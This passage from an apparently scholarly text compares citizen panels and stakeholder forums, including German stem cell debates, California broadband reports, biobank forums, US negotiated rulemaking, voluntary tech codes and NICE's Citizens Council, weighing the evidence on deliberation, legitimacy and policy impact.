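When politicians and citizens sit on the same panel, it is hard to tell what either group would have concluded alone. Several researchers have therefore compared separate forums on much the same issue, one made up of citizens and the other of people with positions to defend. These were real forums, so the members weren't playing a role, but the researchers couldn't control the tasks, timetables and rules, which usually differed within a pair.

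Hendriks and colleagues compared German forums on three criteria: deliberative capacity (roughly, how well members could weigh arguments together), legitimacy in the eyes of outsiders, and impact on policy. Citizens' juries and consensus conferences did well on deliberative capacity but could fall short on legitimacy and impact. Theory predicts something like this, because citizens chosen by lot have no organisation to press for their conclusions afterwards. Surprisingly, forums of partisans also had substantial problems with legitimacy and impact. Including influential organisations evidently doesn't guarantee that outsiders will accept what they agree. These findings come from case studies in one country, so they show that such problems occur but can't tell us how often.

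### Stem cells in parliament and in a citizen conference

A German dispute about embryonic stem cells shows the discussions themselves in more detail. German law banned killing embryos for research but did not regulate imports of stem cells, which scientists obtain by destroying embryos. In January 2002 the German parliament debated motions to ban imports, to permit them and to adopt a compromise. Two years later, two research centres organised a citizen conference on the same conflict. They wrote to 14,000 people, of whom about 400 replied, and drew 20 as members and another 20 as a control group. Seventeen members came to the first weekend and twelve stayed to the end.

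Landwehr and Holzinger (2010), in *Institutional determinants of deliberative interaction*, expected opinions to change most where people can challenge one another directly and must produce a joint result. They coded transcripts of the whole parliamentary debate, which lasted about three and a quarter hours, and a similar length of discussion from the citizens' second weekend. Their unit was the "speech act", which is what a speaker does with an utterance, such as asserting, asking or promising. They counted arguing as "dialogical" when it was part of an exchange, for example when a speaker asked a question, contradicted someone or justified a claim.

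| | Parliament | Citizen conference |
|---|---|---|
| Speech acts coded | 1,396 | 908 |
| Arguing, share of all speech acts | 76% | 70% |
| Bargaining, share of all speech acts | 2% | 15% |
| Dialogical, share of arguing speech acts | 16% | 56% |
| Plain assertions | 500 | 48 |
| Questions | 0 | 67 |
| Contradictions | 25 | 66 |

The citizens talked to one another, while the politicians mostly delivered speeches, largely because parliament had fixed the list of speakers in advance and enforced strict time limits. The high figure for bargaining among the citizens mostly reflects discussion of practical matters, such as when to meet the next day, and none of them made threats or promises.

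Of the 460 politicians who had signed one of the motions beforehand, only one voted for a different motion in the first ballot, and that member went back to the original choice in the second. This was a free vote, so party discipline is not an obvious explanation. The accountability experiments suggest another explanation, that people who have publicly committed to a position concentrate on defending it.

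The other 138 politicians had signed nothing. They were more likely than the signatories to vote for the compromise (45% compared with 35%) and less likely to vote for a ban (33% versus 47%). The debate may have persuaded some of them, but undecided people often choose the middle option anyway. When Landwehr and Holzinger sent these politicians a questionnaire nearly four years later, 26 replied, and one reported switching from supporting a ban to supporting the compromise.

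The citizens' views changed more. Over the three weekends, they came to give more weight to the social and political aspects of stem cell research and less to health and economic ones, while the control group's ranking stayed stable. They also became more critical of the technology. Straight after the expert hearing, about half said it had made them more sceptical. However, the citizens had chosen mostly critical experts for the hearing, so the group was probably leaning that way already. Letting members choose the experts limits the organisers' influence, but it also allows a panel to reinforce its own opinions.

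Landwehr and Holzinger conclude that opinions changed substantially in the citizen conference and hardly at all in parliament. This describes the two events accurately, but Landwehr and Holzinger measured change differently in each. A politician who came to doubt the medical benefits but still voted for the motion they had signed would count as unchanged, while a citizen with the same doubts would count as changed, whatever policy they favoured.

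The two groups were also at different stages. By the time of the debate, the issue had been before parliament for more than six months, and two expert commissions had reported. Any politicians who changed their minds during the autumn had done so before the comparison began. The researchers followed the citizens through all three weekends of meetings, starting when they knew little about the subject. The citizens could therefore be expected to learn more than the politicians, who were observed only in the last three hours of work on a subject they already knew.

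Parliament isn't a stakeholder panel either. One of the two commissions, the National Ethics Council, came closer, because the Chancellor had appointed interest-group representatives to it as well as experts. Its members could not agree on whether to allow imports, so they set out alternative options instead. The citizens' final vote wasn't unanimous, but they did agree unanimously on a substantial part of their report. Landwehr and Holzinger did not code the council's discussions, so we can't tell whether its members listened to one another less than the citizens did.

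The citizen conference had no influence on the law, which parliament had passed almost two years before the citizens handed over their report. The citizens still took the job of giving advice seriously. The organisers were content to show the range of opinion, but the citizens thought that only a clear majority or a consensus would give politicians a reason to reconsider. They complained that the expert hearing had used up time they needed for drafting.

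### Three reports on broadband access

A comparison from California includes a real stakeholder panel. In 2006 and 2007, three groups of 12 to 14 people published advice on how to widen access to broadband internet, while cities and private providers were arguing about whether cities should build their own networks. Two university centres organised a citizen conference. The city of San Francisco convened a task force of representatives from local businesses, charities and non-profit organisations. A think tank brought together media activists from various communities to plan a campaign. Raphael and Karpowitz coded all 858 sentences in the three final reports for *Good publicity* (2013).

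Coders first identified conclusions, meaning recommendations or decisions that a majority of the group had endorsed. They also marked reasons, evidence, moral principles and opposing views. A statement counted as evidence only if the same sentence or a footnote supported it with, for example, a statistic, a research finding or a personal story. "This would be quick and cheap" is a reason, while "75% of Americans believe this would work" is evidence. Coders then checked whether anything elsewhere in the report supported each of 330 conclusions. A conclusion was "fully supported" if they could link it to a moral principle, an opposing view, and either a reason or evidence. Agreement between coders was at least 93% for sentence types and at least 89% for links.

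| | Citizens | Activists | Stakeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences coded | 167 | 475 | 216 |
| Sentences giving a reason without evidence | 37% | 18% | 15% |
| Sentences giving evidence | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| Conclusions checked | 87 | 116 | 127 |
| Linked to a reason or evidence | 79% | 83% | 80% |
| Linked to a moral principle | 43% | 53% | 42% |
| Linked to an opposing view | 40% | 49% | 0% |
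| Fully supported | 23% | 36% | 0% |
| No support at all | 14% | 14% | 20% |

The citizens' report contained no evidence, and the stakeholders' report mentioned no opposing view. But when reasons and evidence are counted together, the three reports supported almost the same share of their conclusions.

Some figures in the article's text and table don't match. According to the text, about a quarter of the citizens' and activists' conclusions could be compared with an opposing view, but the table gives 40% and 49%. The table also shows opposing views in 0.9% of the sentences in the stakeholders' report and moral principles in none. Yet the text quotes a moral principle from that report and describes the report as containing no opposing views. The most likely explanation is that these two figures are swapped in the table.

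The citizens and the activists also treated opposing views differently. The citizens wanted cities to build public networks but acknowledged that local governments can be less efficient than private companies. When they included an opposing view with a conclusion, they presented it as worth considering in 69% of cases and never as illegitimate. The activists mentioned opposing views more often but used pejorative language in 70% of those cases. For example, they described telecommunications companies as wanting to limit "threatening innovation".

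The study measured reports rather than discussions, so it isn't good evidence that citizens are fair-minded but poorly informed, or that stakeholders know the facts but ignore objections. Raphael and Karpowitz interviewed the organisers, and what they learned undermines both conclusions.

Members of the San Francisco task force disagreed about who should run the network and how to price it. But the city wanted advice only on reaching residents without broadband, so the city employee who wrote the report could treat the other disputes as outside what the group had been asked to do. The report therefore presented the city's plan for a free basic service and paid faster ones without giving reasons or objections. The citizens had received research and statistics in their briefing materials and had talked at length about their own experiences. Their report left all this out because the organisers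 modelled it on earlier conference reports, which didn't discuss evidence, and never prompted the members to add any.

The panels also differed in who decided the final wording of their reports. The citizens went through the draft line by line and kept only wording that everyone accepted. The stakeholders and activists could comment on drafts, but the organisers made the final decisions. Coders checked each report for 16 facts about the panel's process, such as who had paid and how members were chosen. They found 10 in the citizens' report, 11 in the activists' and 3 in the stakeholders'. None of the reports included the rule for reaching decisions. A reader of the stakeholders' report could easily have mistaken the city's policy for the panel's advice. The commissioner had more control over the stakeholders' report than over the citizens', although critics usually worry that citizen panels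 depend too much on the commissioner.

The organisers recruited the citizens from groups that were unlikely to have broadband, including people on low incomes, disabled people and rural residents, rather than from a cross-section of the public. These members had no mandate from an organisation, but they had a direct stake in the result, so they were closer to patients whose treatment is under review than to a typical citizen panel. That makes their respect for opposing views more impressive, although the need to persuade a divided policy community encouraged a respectful tone. One of the researchers had helped to organise the conference, and the other had evaluated it.

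The article's significance tests do not solve these problems. They show that the sentences in one report differ from those in another by more than chance would explain, but there was only one report of each kind, and a different author might have changed every figure. Raphael and Karpowitz say they cannot generalise to other panels, and they present the study mainly as a test of their coding method.

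### Biobanks in Western Australia and British Columbia

The two biobank forums in Western Australia were much better matched. Only the citizens' DRI score rose, which appears to support the theory that a mandate makes delegates rigid.

The way the stakeholders were selected weakens that interpretation. The health department commissioned both forums, and according to Participedia's *Western Australia Deliberative Public Forums on Biobanking* (2019), it chose the stakeholders at random from the members of genetic support groups. They were unlikely to have instructions from an organisation or to need its permission to change their minds. Many probably had personal experience of a genetic condition and firm views about research on it. If the difference between the two forums is real, prior knowledge or personal involvement may explain it better than a mandate.

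Their advice also had different uses. The stakeholders' advice was to inform the policy of the Genetic Support Council of Western Australia, and the citizens' advice the health department's guidelines on biobanks and genetic databases. The stakeholders may have concentrated on what their own council should do, while the citizens had to think about rules for everyone. Participedia does not compare the two sets of recommendations, so the pair is more useful for studying how the members reasoned than for learning whether they wanted different policies.

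Citizen panels can influence policy, as this one seems to have done. Molster, Maxwell and colleagues (2012) report in *An Australian approach to the policy translation of deliberated citizen perspectives* that the health department adopted the citizens' recommendations as policy. The panel's commissioner was writing guidelines at the time and wanted advice on them, two advantages that the German conference on stem cells lacked.

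It is less clear how much of the policy came from the citizens. Molster and colleagues helped design the forum, so they are describing their own work. The department also consulted a group of officials from several departments, two stakeholder advisory committees and the general public. If the committees had already made the same recommendations, the guidelines might have been much the same without the citizens.

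This uncertainty is common. The review *The reported impact of public involvement in biobanks* found 18 biobanks that had involved the public in their governance. Twelve reported new guidelines or policies as a result, but in most cases the reported effect was vague; one biobank, for example, said only that it had received "valuable input".

The Australian forums followed a method that researchers had developed in British Columbia in 2007. Secko, Preto and colleagues report in *Informed consent in biobank research* that the Canadian panel had 21 members, recruited by dialling random telephone numbers and balancing the sample. There was no matching stakeholder panel, but the funding is relevant to the question of capture. The funders included a cancer agency's tumour tissue repository and a national network of such repositories, both of which had an obvious interest in how the province regulated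 biobanks.

*Mad scientists bend the frame of biobank governance in British Columbia* (Walmsley, 2009) gives some reason to doubt that this panel simply absorbed what the organisers presented. Walmsley facilitated one of the small groups and analysed its first day of deliberation. One member brought up a discredited theory that a polio vaccine had started the HIV epidemic. Walmsley didn't know what to write on the flip chart until another member restated the point by asking how anyone could know that scientists would comply with whatever rules were made, and what would happen if they didn't. The group returned to the idea of the rogue scientist throughout the day and used it to question the assurances of scientific, legal and ethical experts.

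A coder looking for sound evidence would have given the HIV story a low score, yet it led the group to a serious question about enforcement. But Walmsley was describing eight people at an event her own team had designed to encourage such challenges. A panel with a fuller agenda or a less patient facilitator might have moved on. Distrusting scientists in general is also easier than noticing that a briefing omits a particular option.

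### How far a matched pair can go

A single pair of cases can disprove a sweeping claim. For example, the citizens' broadband report, whose wording every member had approved, is evidence against the claim that ordinary people can't deal fairly with opposing arguments. But we can't tell from one pair what usually happens, because either panel may be unusual.

More pairs would make it easier to rule out luck. If the two kinds of panel were equally good and researchers compared six pairs on the same measure, the citizens would score higher in all six only about 1.6% of the time (0.5 to the power 6). The existing pairs can't be combined in this way because they use different measures. Researchers may also be more likely to choose or publish pairs that show a contrast. Landwehr and Holzinger picked the two forums in the stem cell dispute that they expected to differ most.

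Even six consistent results could mislead if every pair had the same flaw. In both the stem cell and the broadband comparisons, the citizens spent more time in face-to-face discussion than the partisans. If that were true of every pair, adding more pairs would not show how much of the difference in results came from the extra time. Researchers would need pairs with different imbalances, including some in which the stakeholders had more time, better facilitation or the right to approve their own report. They could also give both groups the same structured task, as in Deliberative Mapping, a British method in which specialists and citizens appraise the same list of options.

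Paired cases are more useful for finding out why two panels differed. Raphael and Karpowitz traced the missing evidence and objections to particular drafting decisions by asking the organisers. Counting sentences would not have revealed this link. Landwehr and Holzinger call for more comparisons in which the rules vary and other conditions stay as constant as possible. A health department that is already planning a stakeholder forum and a citizen forum, as Western Australia's was, could run such a comparison cheaply. It would need to ask both forums for advice on the same policy, survey the members before and after, and let each group approve the wording of its own report.

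## The record of stakeholder bargaining: negotiated rules and voluntary codes

Matched pairs of panels are scarce, but the United States has a long series of stakeholder panels that followed similar procedures. Since 1983, federal agencies have sometimes asked committees of interested parties to negotiate the text of a regulation before proposing it. Regulations and lawsuits leave public records, so researchers have been able to check whether the committees' agreements lasted.

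### How a committee negotiates a rule

A US agency normally writes a draft rule itself, publishes it, invites comments from anyone who cares to send them, and then issues a final version with its reasons. Negotiated rulemaking adds a stage at the beginning. The lawyer Philip Harter developed the idea in 1982, and Congress endorsed it in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, of which FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* calls him the principal architect. Carey (2021), in *Negotiated Rulemaking*, describes the steps:

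1. The agency considers whether the rule suits negotiation. It should affect a limited number of interests, and a balanced committee should have a reasonable chance of agreeing within a fixed time. The agency may hire a "convener" to sound people out.
2. The agency publishes a notice that lists the affected interests and the people it proposes to seat. Anyone who feels left out has at least 30 days to apply.
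3. The committee meets, often with a neutral facilitator. It normally has at most 25 members, including at least one from the agency.
4. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency usually publishes the agreed text as its proposed rule, although it doesn't have to.
5. The public comments as usual, and the agency issues a final rule that people can challenge in court.

Consensus means unanimity unless the committee unanimously chooses another definition. A committee on hospice payments settled for a package that every member "could live with", and another on aircraft lavatories allowed up to two negative votes in each issue area.

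Unanimity gives each member a veto, but that veto provides less bargaining power when the agency can write the rule alone. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) recounts that Harter wanted the agency's negotiator to tell the others what the agency would probably do if the talks failed. A trade association that expects a harsh rule may sign a moderate one without changing its mind, so its signature is weak evidence that anyone persuaded it.

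A dispute over haze at the Grand Canyon illustrates what bargaining can achieve. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that a coal-fired power station cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, averaged over 30 days. Environmental groups wanted 90%, averaged over three hours. After two months of talks, the owners and the environmental groups agreed on 90%, averaged over a full year, which allowed the station to miss the target in some weeks if it made up the difference in others. The talks took place outside the formal negotiated rulemaking procedure, but supporters of that procedure often cite them as a model.

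Then five irrigation districts that bought the plant's electricity, but had taken no part in the talks, sued because they expected higher energy costs. The court upheld the rule, but the case fits the prediction that negotiators will reach agreements that shift burdens onto people outside the talks.

### Does negotiation save time?

Advocates promised that negotiation would produce rules faster and with fewer lawsuits. Their main evidence on speed was a 1992 study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong, who found that EPA rules took 1,108 days on average. Four negotiated rules from the same period averaged 778 days, about eleven months less.

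In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) looked at all twelve negotiated rules that the EPA had completed by the end of 1996. They took an average of 1,013 days, so the time saved shrank to about three months. When Coglianese added three unfinished rules, counting them as if the EPA had issued them that December, the average rose to 1,129 days and the saving disappeared.

The table shows how much the answer depends on which rules count. The last two rows are recalculated from the dates that Coglianese published.

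| EPA negotiated rules counted | Average days | Difference from 1,108 days |
|---|---|---|
| Four rules, dated from internal EPA files | 778 | 330 faster |
| Same four, dated from the public notice of negotiation | 647 | 461 faster |
| All twelve completed rules | 1,013 | 95 faster |
| Twelve completed and three unfinished | 1,129 | 21 slower |
| Twelve, minus the farmworker rule | 876 | 232 faster |
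| Twelve, minus the farmworker and equipment-leak rules | 781 | 327 faster |

Leaving out two slow rules restores almost all of the eleven-month difference. One protected farmworkers from pesticides and took nearly seven years, after a party had left the negotiations. The other covered leaks from chemical equipment. Harter attributed its delay not to the negotiations but to Congress changing the Clean Air Act and the EPA folding the agreement into a much larger regulation. Coglianese agreed about the cause but replied that new laws delay ordinary rules as well.

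That reply is convincing. Some very slow cases also raise the average for ordinary rules, whose median was only 872 days. The median for the original four negotiated rules was almost the same, at 868 days. It falls to 777 with all twelve and rises to 1,104 with the unfinished three.

Harter also objected that some agencies had published proposals before they decided to negotiate, so counting from the earliest notice would make negotiation look slow. Coglianese answered that he had counted only from when an agency announced its intention to negotiate. This method makes negotiation look faster, because it leaves out months of preparation. Including the preparation recorded in internal files adds 131 days for the original four rules. If the other eight needed as much preparation, the twelve averaged about 1,144 days, five weeks longer than ordinary rules.

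Harter returned to the argument in 2000, and Coglianese answered in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001). By then Harter was also arguing that speed and lawsuits mattered less than the quality of the rules. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, judge that Harter's criticisms of method mostly concern particular cases and don't refute the overall finding. Schuck had proposed bargaining over regulations in 1979, so he was not predisposed to side with Coglianese. But he and Kochevar also think the sample may be too small and too focused on one agency.

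The objection that the sample is small has merit. The twelve rules took from 290 to 2,528 days. If we treat them as a sample of negotiated rules in general, the margin of error on their average is about 400 days either way. Within that margin, negotiation could save more than a year or add ten months.

The comparison could also be misleading if agencies choose to negotiate rules that would have been slow anyway. Coglianese argues in *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* that they do the opposite. The law encourages them to choose rules on which agreement is likely, and an EPA report described its negotiated rules as "second-tier". Coglianese also cites work by Steven Balla and John Wright, who found that negotiated rules took longer even though agencies tended to choose rules they could settle quickly. Nobody has good grounds for promising that negotiation saves time, although the evidence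 doesn't prove that it causes delay.

### Does it prevent lawsuits?

Negotiated EPA rules were challenged in court more often than EPA rules overall. Six of the twelve negotiated rules (50%) faced lawsuits, compared with 26% of all EPA rules in court records for 1987 to 1991 and 35% of significant rules under two major environmental laws between 1980 and 1991. Officials and scholars had repeated for years that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, and a 1993 government review reported that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%. Coglianese traced the 80% figure to speeches by a former head of the EPA and found no analysis behind it.

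Harter had told Congress that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule that the agency issued "intact". The details of the six cases show why the two men could disagree about what to count.

| Rule | Who sued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in schools | An industry group that had signed the committee's limited agreement, and others | Court upheld the rule |
| Underground injection of hazardous waste | Industry and an environmental group, both represented in the talks | Court sent one part back to the EPA |
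| Cleaner petrol | Oil companies and their trade association, and tanker-truck firms with no representative | EPA settled and revised the rule or agreed to |
| Chemical equipment leaks | Chemical firms represented in the talks, mostly over parts outside the negotiation | EPA settled and revised the rule |
| Wood furniture coatings | Three trade associations with no seat | Still in settlement talks in late 1996 |
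| Drinking water data | A water suppliers' association with a seat | Association withdrew after several months |

If we don't count the furniture challenge, because only outsiders sued, or the drinking water challenge, because the association withdrew, the rate for negotiated rules is four of twelve, or 33%, about the same as for significant ordinary rules. If we count only cases decided by judges, the rate for negotiated rules is two of twelve, or 17%, but the rate for ordinary rules also falls, to roughly 10%, because judges decide only about 29% of challenges to EPA rules. Any filter has to apply to both groups, and neither of these shows an advantage for negotiation.

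Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If the true rate of legal challenges were 35%, six or more of the twelve rules would be challenged about 21% of the time. If it were 20%, as the government review reported, that would happen only about 2% of the time. Coglianese's figures are therefore much better evidence against the advocates' claim than for the claim that negotiation causes lawsuits.

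A lawsuit doesn't always mean that a delegate went back on a deal. The drinking water association complained that the final rule contained a monitoring procedure that wasn't in the proposal, and the association had only 45 days to sue.

The petrol case is more relevant to whether delegates can commit the people they represent. The committee included the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, and several other interests. The New York Times presented the agreement as a success. Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the Institute and Texaco sued over a plan to publish data about individual refineries. Two more oil companies followed with complaints about their own figures or limits. In theory, the Institute and the other oil firms on the committee had spoken for them. As in the model of delegation, members could still reject a deal their representatives had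 made, and some had particular interests that their representatives didn't know about or didn't protect.

The equipment-leak case shows that even well-staffed delegates can miss problems in their own field, and that officials who notice them may have reasons to keep quiet. An EPA official told Coglianese that he had realised during the talks that the chemical industry was overlooking problems with compressors. He evidently didn't point this out, and the industry later got the terms changed through its lawsuit.

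### What the participants thought

Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed 101 people who had taken part in eight EPA negotiations and, for comparison, about 50 people involved in six ordinary EPA rules. On average, the negotiators were more satisfied with the resulting rules, and they rated the scientific analysis more highly. They also reported learning more and were more likely to name other participants as a source of information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006), they were more likely to think they had affected the final rule.

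This is some of the best evidence that delegates learn from one another. Someone who files a written comment has little contact with opponents, while a negotiator meets with them for months. But learning what an opponent wants helps with hard bargaining as well as open-minded discussion, and we can't tell from the interviews which way people used what they learned.

However, negotiators spent nearly twice as much as the others relative to their resources, and were more than three times as likely to complain that the process took too long. Siegler, who wrote *Regulatory Negotiations and Other Rulemaking Processes* (1997) from experience as a negotiator for the American Petroleum Institute, had earlier called the process "extremely resource-intensive and stressful". A small charity would probably find it even harder than an oil industry body. Environmental groups were significantly less satisfied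 than other participants, while EPA officials gave the highest ratings.

In a draft of the second stage, 85% of negotiators and 76% of the others said they got at least as much out of taking part as they put in, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of interviewees may also have made negotiation look better than it was. Only six of the 101 came from talks that had failed, and the researchers dropped the contentious farmworker rule because they had trouble finding people to interview.

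Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, treat legitimacy as a benefit in its own right. Harter went further and argued that negotiated rules tend to be stricter yet cheaper to follow. Coglianese objected that Langbein and Kerwin had measured people's opinions of the rules without examining the rules themselves. Participants can all be satisfied with a rule that imposes costs on people outside the negotiation.

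That possibility is why people worry about capture. In the 1990s an official at the Department of Education promised companies that service student loans that the department would follow a negotiated consensus unless it had compelling reasons not to. Judge Richard Posner wrote that this sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated", and ruled that the promise was not binding. The law professor William Funk studied EPA standards for wood stoves and found that the agency's published explanation, which he called "a fictional narrative", presented the results of bargaining as if the agency had reasoned its way to them.

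Schuck and Kochevar reply that public comments and court review should catch a rule that harms the public. They add that organised interests also influence ordinary rules, but less visibly. The second argument is strong, but the first depends on somebody outside the committee noticing the harm and being able to afford a lawyer. The Grand Canyon irrigation districts could sue, but households that each lose a euro or two a year probably wouldn't.

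### Who still uses it

Agencies have rarely negotiated rules. By the end of 1996 they had announced 67 negotiations, abandoned 13 before reaching any agreement, and issued 35 final rules, fewer than one in a thousand of all rules issued in that period. Use has since declined, and Congress required most of the later committees.

| Period | New committees or announcements | Required by law |
|---|---|---|
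| 1991–1999 | 63 | 37% |
| 2000–2007 | 22 | 68% |
| December 2007–April 2013 | 13 | 85% |

Carey attributes the decline partly to cost and partly to a perceived lack of support from the White House office that reviews regulations. Schuck and Kochevar think the method works best with a moderate number of clearly defined groups whose interests conflict. They contrast this with the committees that wrote school standards under the No Child Left Behind Act, where parents, businesses and many others had overlapping interests and little to trade.

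The Department of Education remains the main regular user of negotiated rulemaking, because the law generally requires it to negotiate rules on student aid. In the summer of 2025 a committee failed to agree on which employers should qualify for a scheme that forgives public servants' student debts, and the department issued its own rule that October. Another committee reached consensus on new student loan limits in November, and a third reached consensus on how to hold colleges accountable in January 2026. Since the department can write the rule itself whenever talks fail, we can't tell from these agreements how far its critics changed their minds.

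An EPA committee had the task of reducing the reporting requirements for recycled by-products, but some members wanted this much less than others, and the talks ended in stalemate. The Recycled Materials Association's *EPA's Federal Advisory Committee for the Negotiated Rulemaking* attributes the stalemate to this difference, the complexity of the rules and the variety of materials. The association represents one of the industries concerned, but its explanation makes sense, because members who are content with the present rules have little reason to compromise.

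### Hundreds of environmental cases

Researchers have also tried to measure the quality of decisions by coding published case studies. In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002), Thomas Beierle analysed 239 cases of public involvement in American environmental decisions. In most of them, he found evidence that participants had improved on the status quo and contributed new information or ideas. More intensive processes, such as negotiations aimed at consensus, tended to score higher than public meetings.

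This supports the view that stakeholders bring useful knowledge, but the source material probably makes the results look too good. People are more likely to write up a process that went well, and many people who wrote case studies on negotiated rules had taken part in the negotiations. Most case studies also don't compare the outcome with what the agency would have decided alone.

Jens Newig and colleagues (2023) addressed part of this problem by coding 305 environmental decisions from 22 Western democracies, where the amount of participation varied widely. Decisions tended to set higher environmental standards when participants had more power over the result. This is evidence against the fear that giving stakeholders power generally weakens protection. However, the finding is a correlation, and authorities may share power more readily where the local public already favours protection. A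 strict decision may also change little in practice.

Neither collection can show whether delegates or citizens do better. Both include processes with organised groups, with ordinary residents and with a mix of the two, and the researchers were mainly comparing forms of participation. Most of the residents had volunteered or turned up, rather than being chosen by lot as members of citizen panels are.

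### Voluntary codes

Stakeholders also write codes of conduct that no agency has to turn into law. In these talks, the government's usual threat to act alone if nobody agrees is weak or missing.

In 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, invited technology companies, trade associations, academics and privacy groups to draft a code on the commercial use of facial recognition. In June 2015, after 16 months, nine privacy and consumer groups walked out together. They had asked the companies to agree that a business needs consent before using the technology to identify a stranger on a public street by name, and they said no company or trade association in the talks would accept even that.

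The remaining participants, mostly from industry, finished their recommendations in 2016. These encourage companies to be open about how they use the technology but don't require consent. The companies had no reason to give way, because no federal law on facial recognition was likely and they could carry on as before if the talks collapsed. The privacy groups withheld their approval of the code, which was their only real leverage.

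The talks on Do Not Track failed even though the participants were more evenly matched. Do Not Track is a signal that a web browser can send to tell sites that the user doesn't want to be tracked across the web. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards, formed a working group of browser makers, advertising companies, privacy advocates and academics. The group made good progress on the format of the signal but couldn't agree on what a website should do when it received one. Privacy advocates wanted sites to collect less data, while advertisers preferred to restrict only certain uses of it, such as targeted advertising.

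In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default, and advertisers objected that this would express Microsoft's choice, not the user's. The privacy researcher Jonathan Mayer resigned from the group in July 2013, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, the industry's main representative, left that September. The W3C closed the group in 2019 without adopting a standard, because too few companies had implemented the specification. The members' expertise helped with the technical half of the task but did little to settle who should bear the cost of privacy.

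The European Union's code on disinformation got further, partly because the people most likely to object had no veto. In 2018 the European Commission asked online platforms and the advertising industry to draft the code, and gave media organisations, campaigners, fact-checkers and academics seats on a separate "Sounding Board" that could only comment. The board complained that the draft had no meaningful commitments or measurable objectives, but Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations still signed the code.

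A stronger version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments and 34 signatories, this time including fact-checkers and civil society groups. By then the EU was about to adopt the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to reduce the risks they create and lets regulators take codes into account. Twitter left in 2023, but most of the other big platforms stayed, and in 2025 the Commission recognised the text as a code of conduct under the act. The prospect of a law seems to have toughened the commitments more than discussion did. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also backed by a law.

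### Movement without evidence of openness

Delegates in all these forums made concessions, traded or refused to do either, but hardly anyone recorded their private beliefs before and after. The Grand Canyon negotiators may have come to respect each other's reasons, or they may only have found terms that suited both sides. The companies that rejected a consent requirement for facial recognition may also have listened carefully before they did so.

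The record is more informative about expertise. Delegates were good at finding terms that an outsider might not have thought of, such as the annual average at the Grand Canyon. They were much less successful when the dispute was about whose interests should come first, as with consent to facial recognition. People need little technical knowledge to have a view on whether a shop may identify them by name as they walk past, but no citizen panel considered that question alongside the stakeholders. Nor did anyone give a citizen panel the same task as a negotiated rulemaking committee or the drafters of the other two codes, so we can't tell from this record whether citizens would have listened better or reached a fairer result.

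## A long-running case: NICE's Citizens Council

In England, by contrast, the public body NICE has consulted both organised interests and ordinary citizens on and off since 2002, though mostly on different questions.

NICE, now the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, has advised the National Health Service (NHS) since 1999 on which treatments are worth paying for. Its main measure of benefit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year in perfect health, or two years at half that quality of life. From 2004 until April 2026, NICE normally considered a treatment good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 for each QALY it added.

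This calculation can't settle whether a year of life should count for more if the patient is a child, or whether the NHS should pay extra to save someone who is about to die. NICE calls the answers to such questions "social value judgements". *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019) recounts that NICE acknowledged it had "no particular legitimacy" to decide the public's values and set up a Citizens Council of 30 people to advise on them.

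NICE also faced political pressure. Its chair, Michael Rawlins, said that an inquiry into the deaths of children after heart surgery in Bristol had reinforced the case for involving the public. Critics suspected that the council was a public relations exercise. The head of the Patients Association said that many people could see it as a "toothless tiger" because it would have no say on individual treatments (Gulland, 2002, *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients*). Rawlins replied that NICE carried out 30 to 40 appraisals a year, that a council for each would be very expensive, and that many appraisals needed scientific judgement. Members received £150 a day, so their fees for one three-day meeting came to £13,500. Forty such meetings would have cost £540,000 in fees, plus the cost of facilitators, venues and travel.

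### Who could join

The members were selected only partly at random. NICE hired a specialist company, Vision 21, which advertised for applicants. A minister told parliament that the company then used "a combination of random selection and telephone interviews" and balanced the group by age, social circumstances, ethnicity, region and ability (Hansard, 2002).

Chance therefore played a part only after people had volunteered, and the interviews gave the recruiters some discretion. Organisers of a two-stage lottery can at least work out how many of the people they invited declined, but organisers who advertise can't tell how many people saw the advertisement and chose not to respond.

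*Members of the Citizens Council, 2002-05* lists an electrician, a taxi driver, a milliner, a retired head teacher and a former pilot among the first 30 members. Six of the 30 were over 60. The mix was impressive, but Charlton's description of the council as a "representative sample" is too generous, because nobody knows how far the applicants' opinions differed from other people's.

NICE barred anyone who worked in the NHS, private medicine, government health departments or the healthcare industries, or for organisations that supported patient or industry groups, according to HSJ (2002). Rawlins wanted genuinely lay people. *Patient and public involvement* gives the usual reason for such a rule, which is that people without a strong interest in an issue can act as neutral arbiters, much like jurors. The published rule excluded people for their affiliations rather than their experience, so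 a person with diabetes could apparently join but an employee of a diabetes charity could not.

Organised interests had other ways to influence NICE. Its Partners Council brought together organisations of patients, health professionals and industry. *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health and health care* (Shah, Cookson and colleagues, 2011) reports that stakeholders also sat on NICE's board and on the groups that wrote its clinical guidelines. Patient groups and lay members took part in drug appraisals. *Setting up a Citizens Council* (2006) describes how NICE considered these arrangements when deciding what kind of question to give the citizens. NICE gave the citizens general moral questions and involved stakeholders in its governance and its guidance on particular treatments. That was a sensible division of labour, but it means we can't compare how the Partners Council and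 the Citizens Council would have answered the same question.

### Four meetings on video

Few citizen panels have been studied as closely as NICE's Citizens Council. In *Doing deliberation*, Davies, Wetherell and Barnett (2006) studied its first meeting, in Salford in November 2002, using their own observations and video recordings. The transcript of that meeting ran to 28,857 lines. They looked at how the meeting divided its time between activities, what members made of the expert witnesses, and how much of the talk was deliberation. They followed three more meetings, in Cardiff, Sheffield and Brighton, up to May 2004. They used transcripts to measure the talk at the first three of the four meetings, but ran out of time to do the same for the last.

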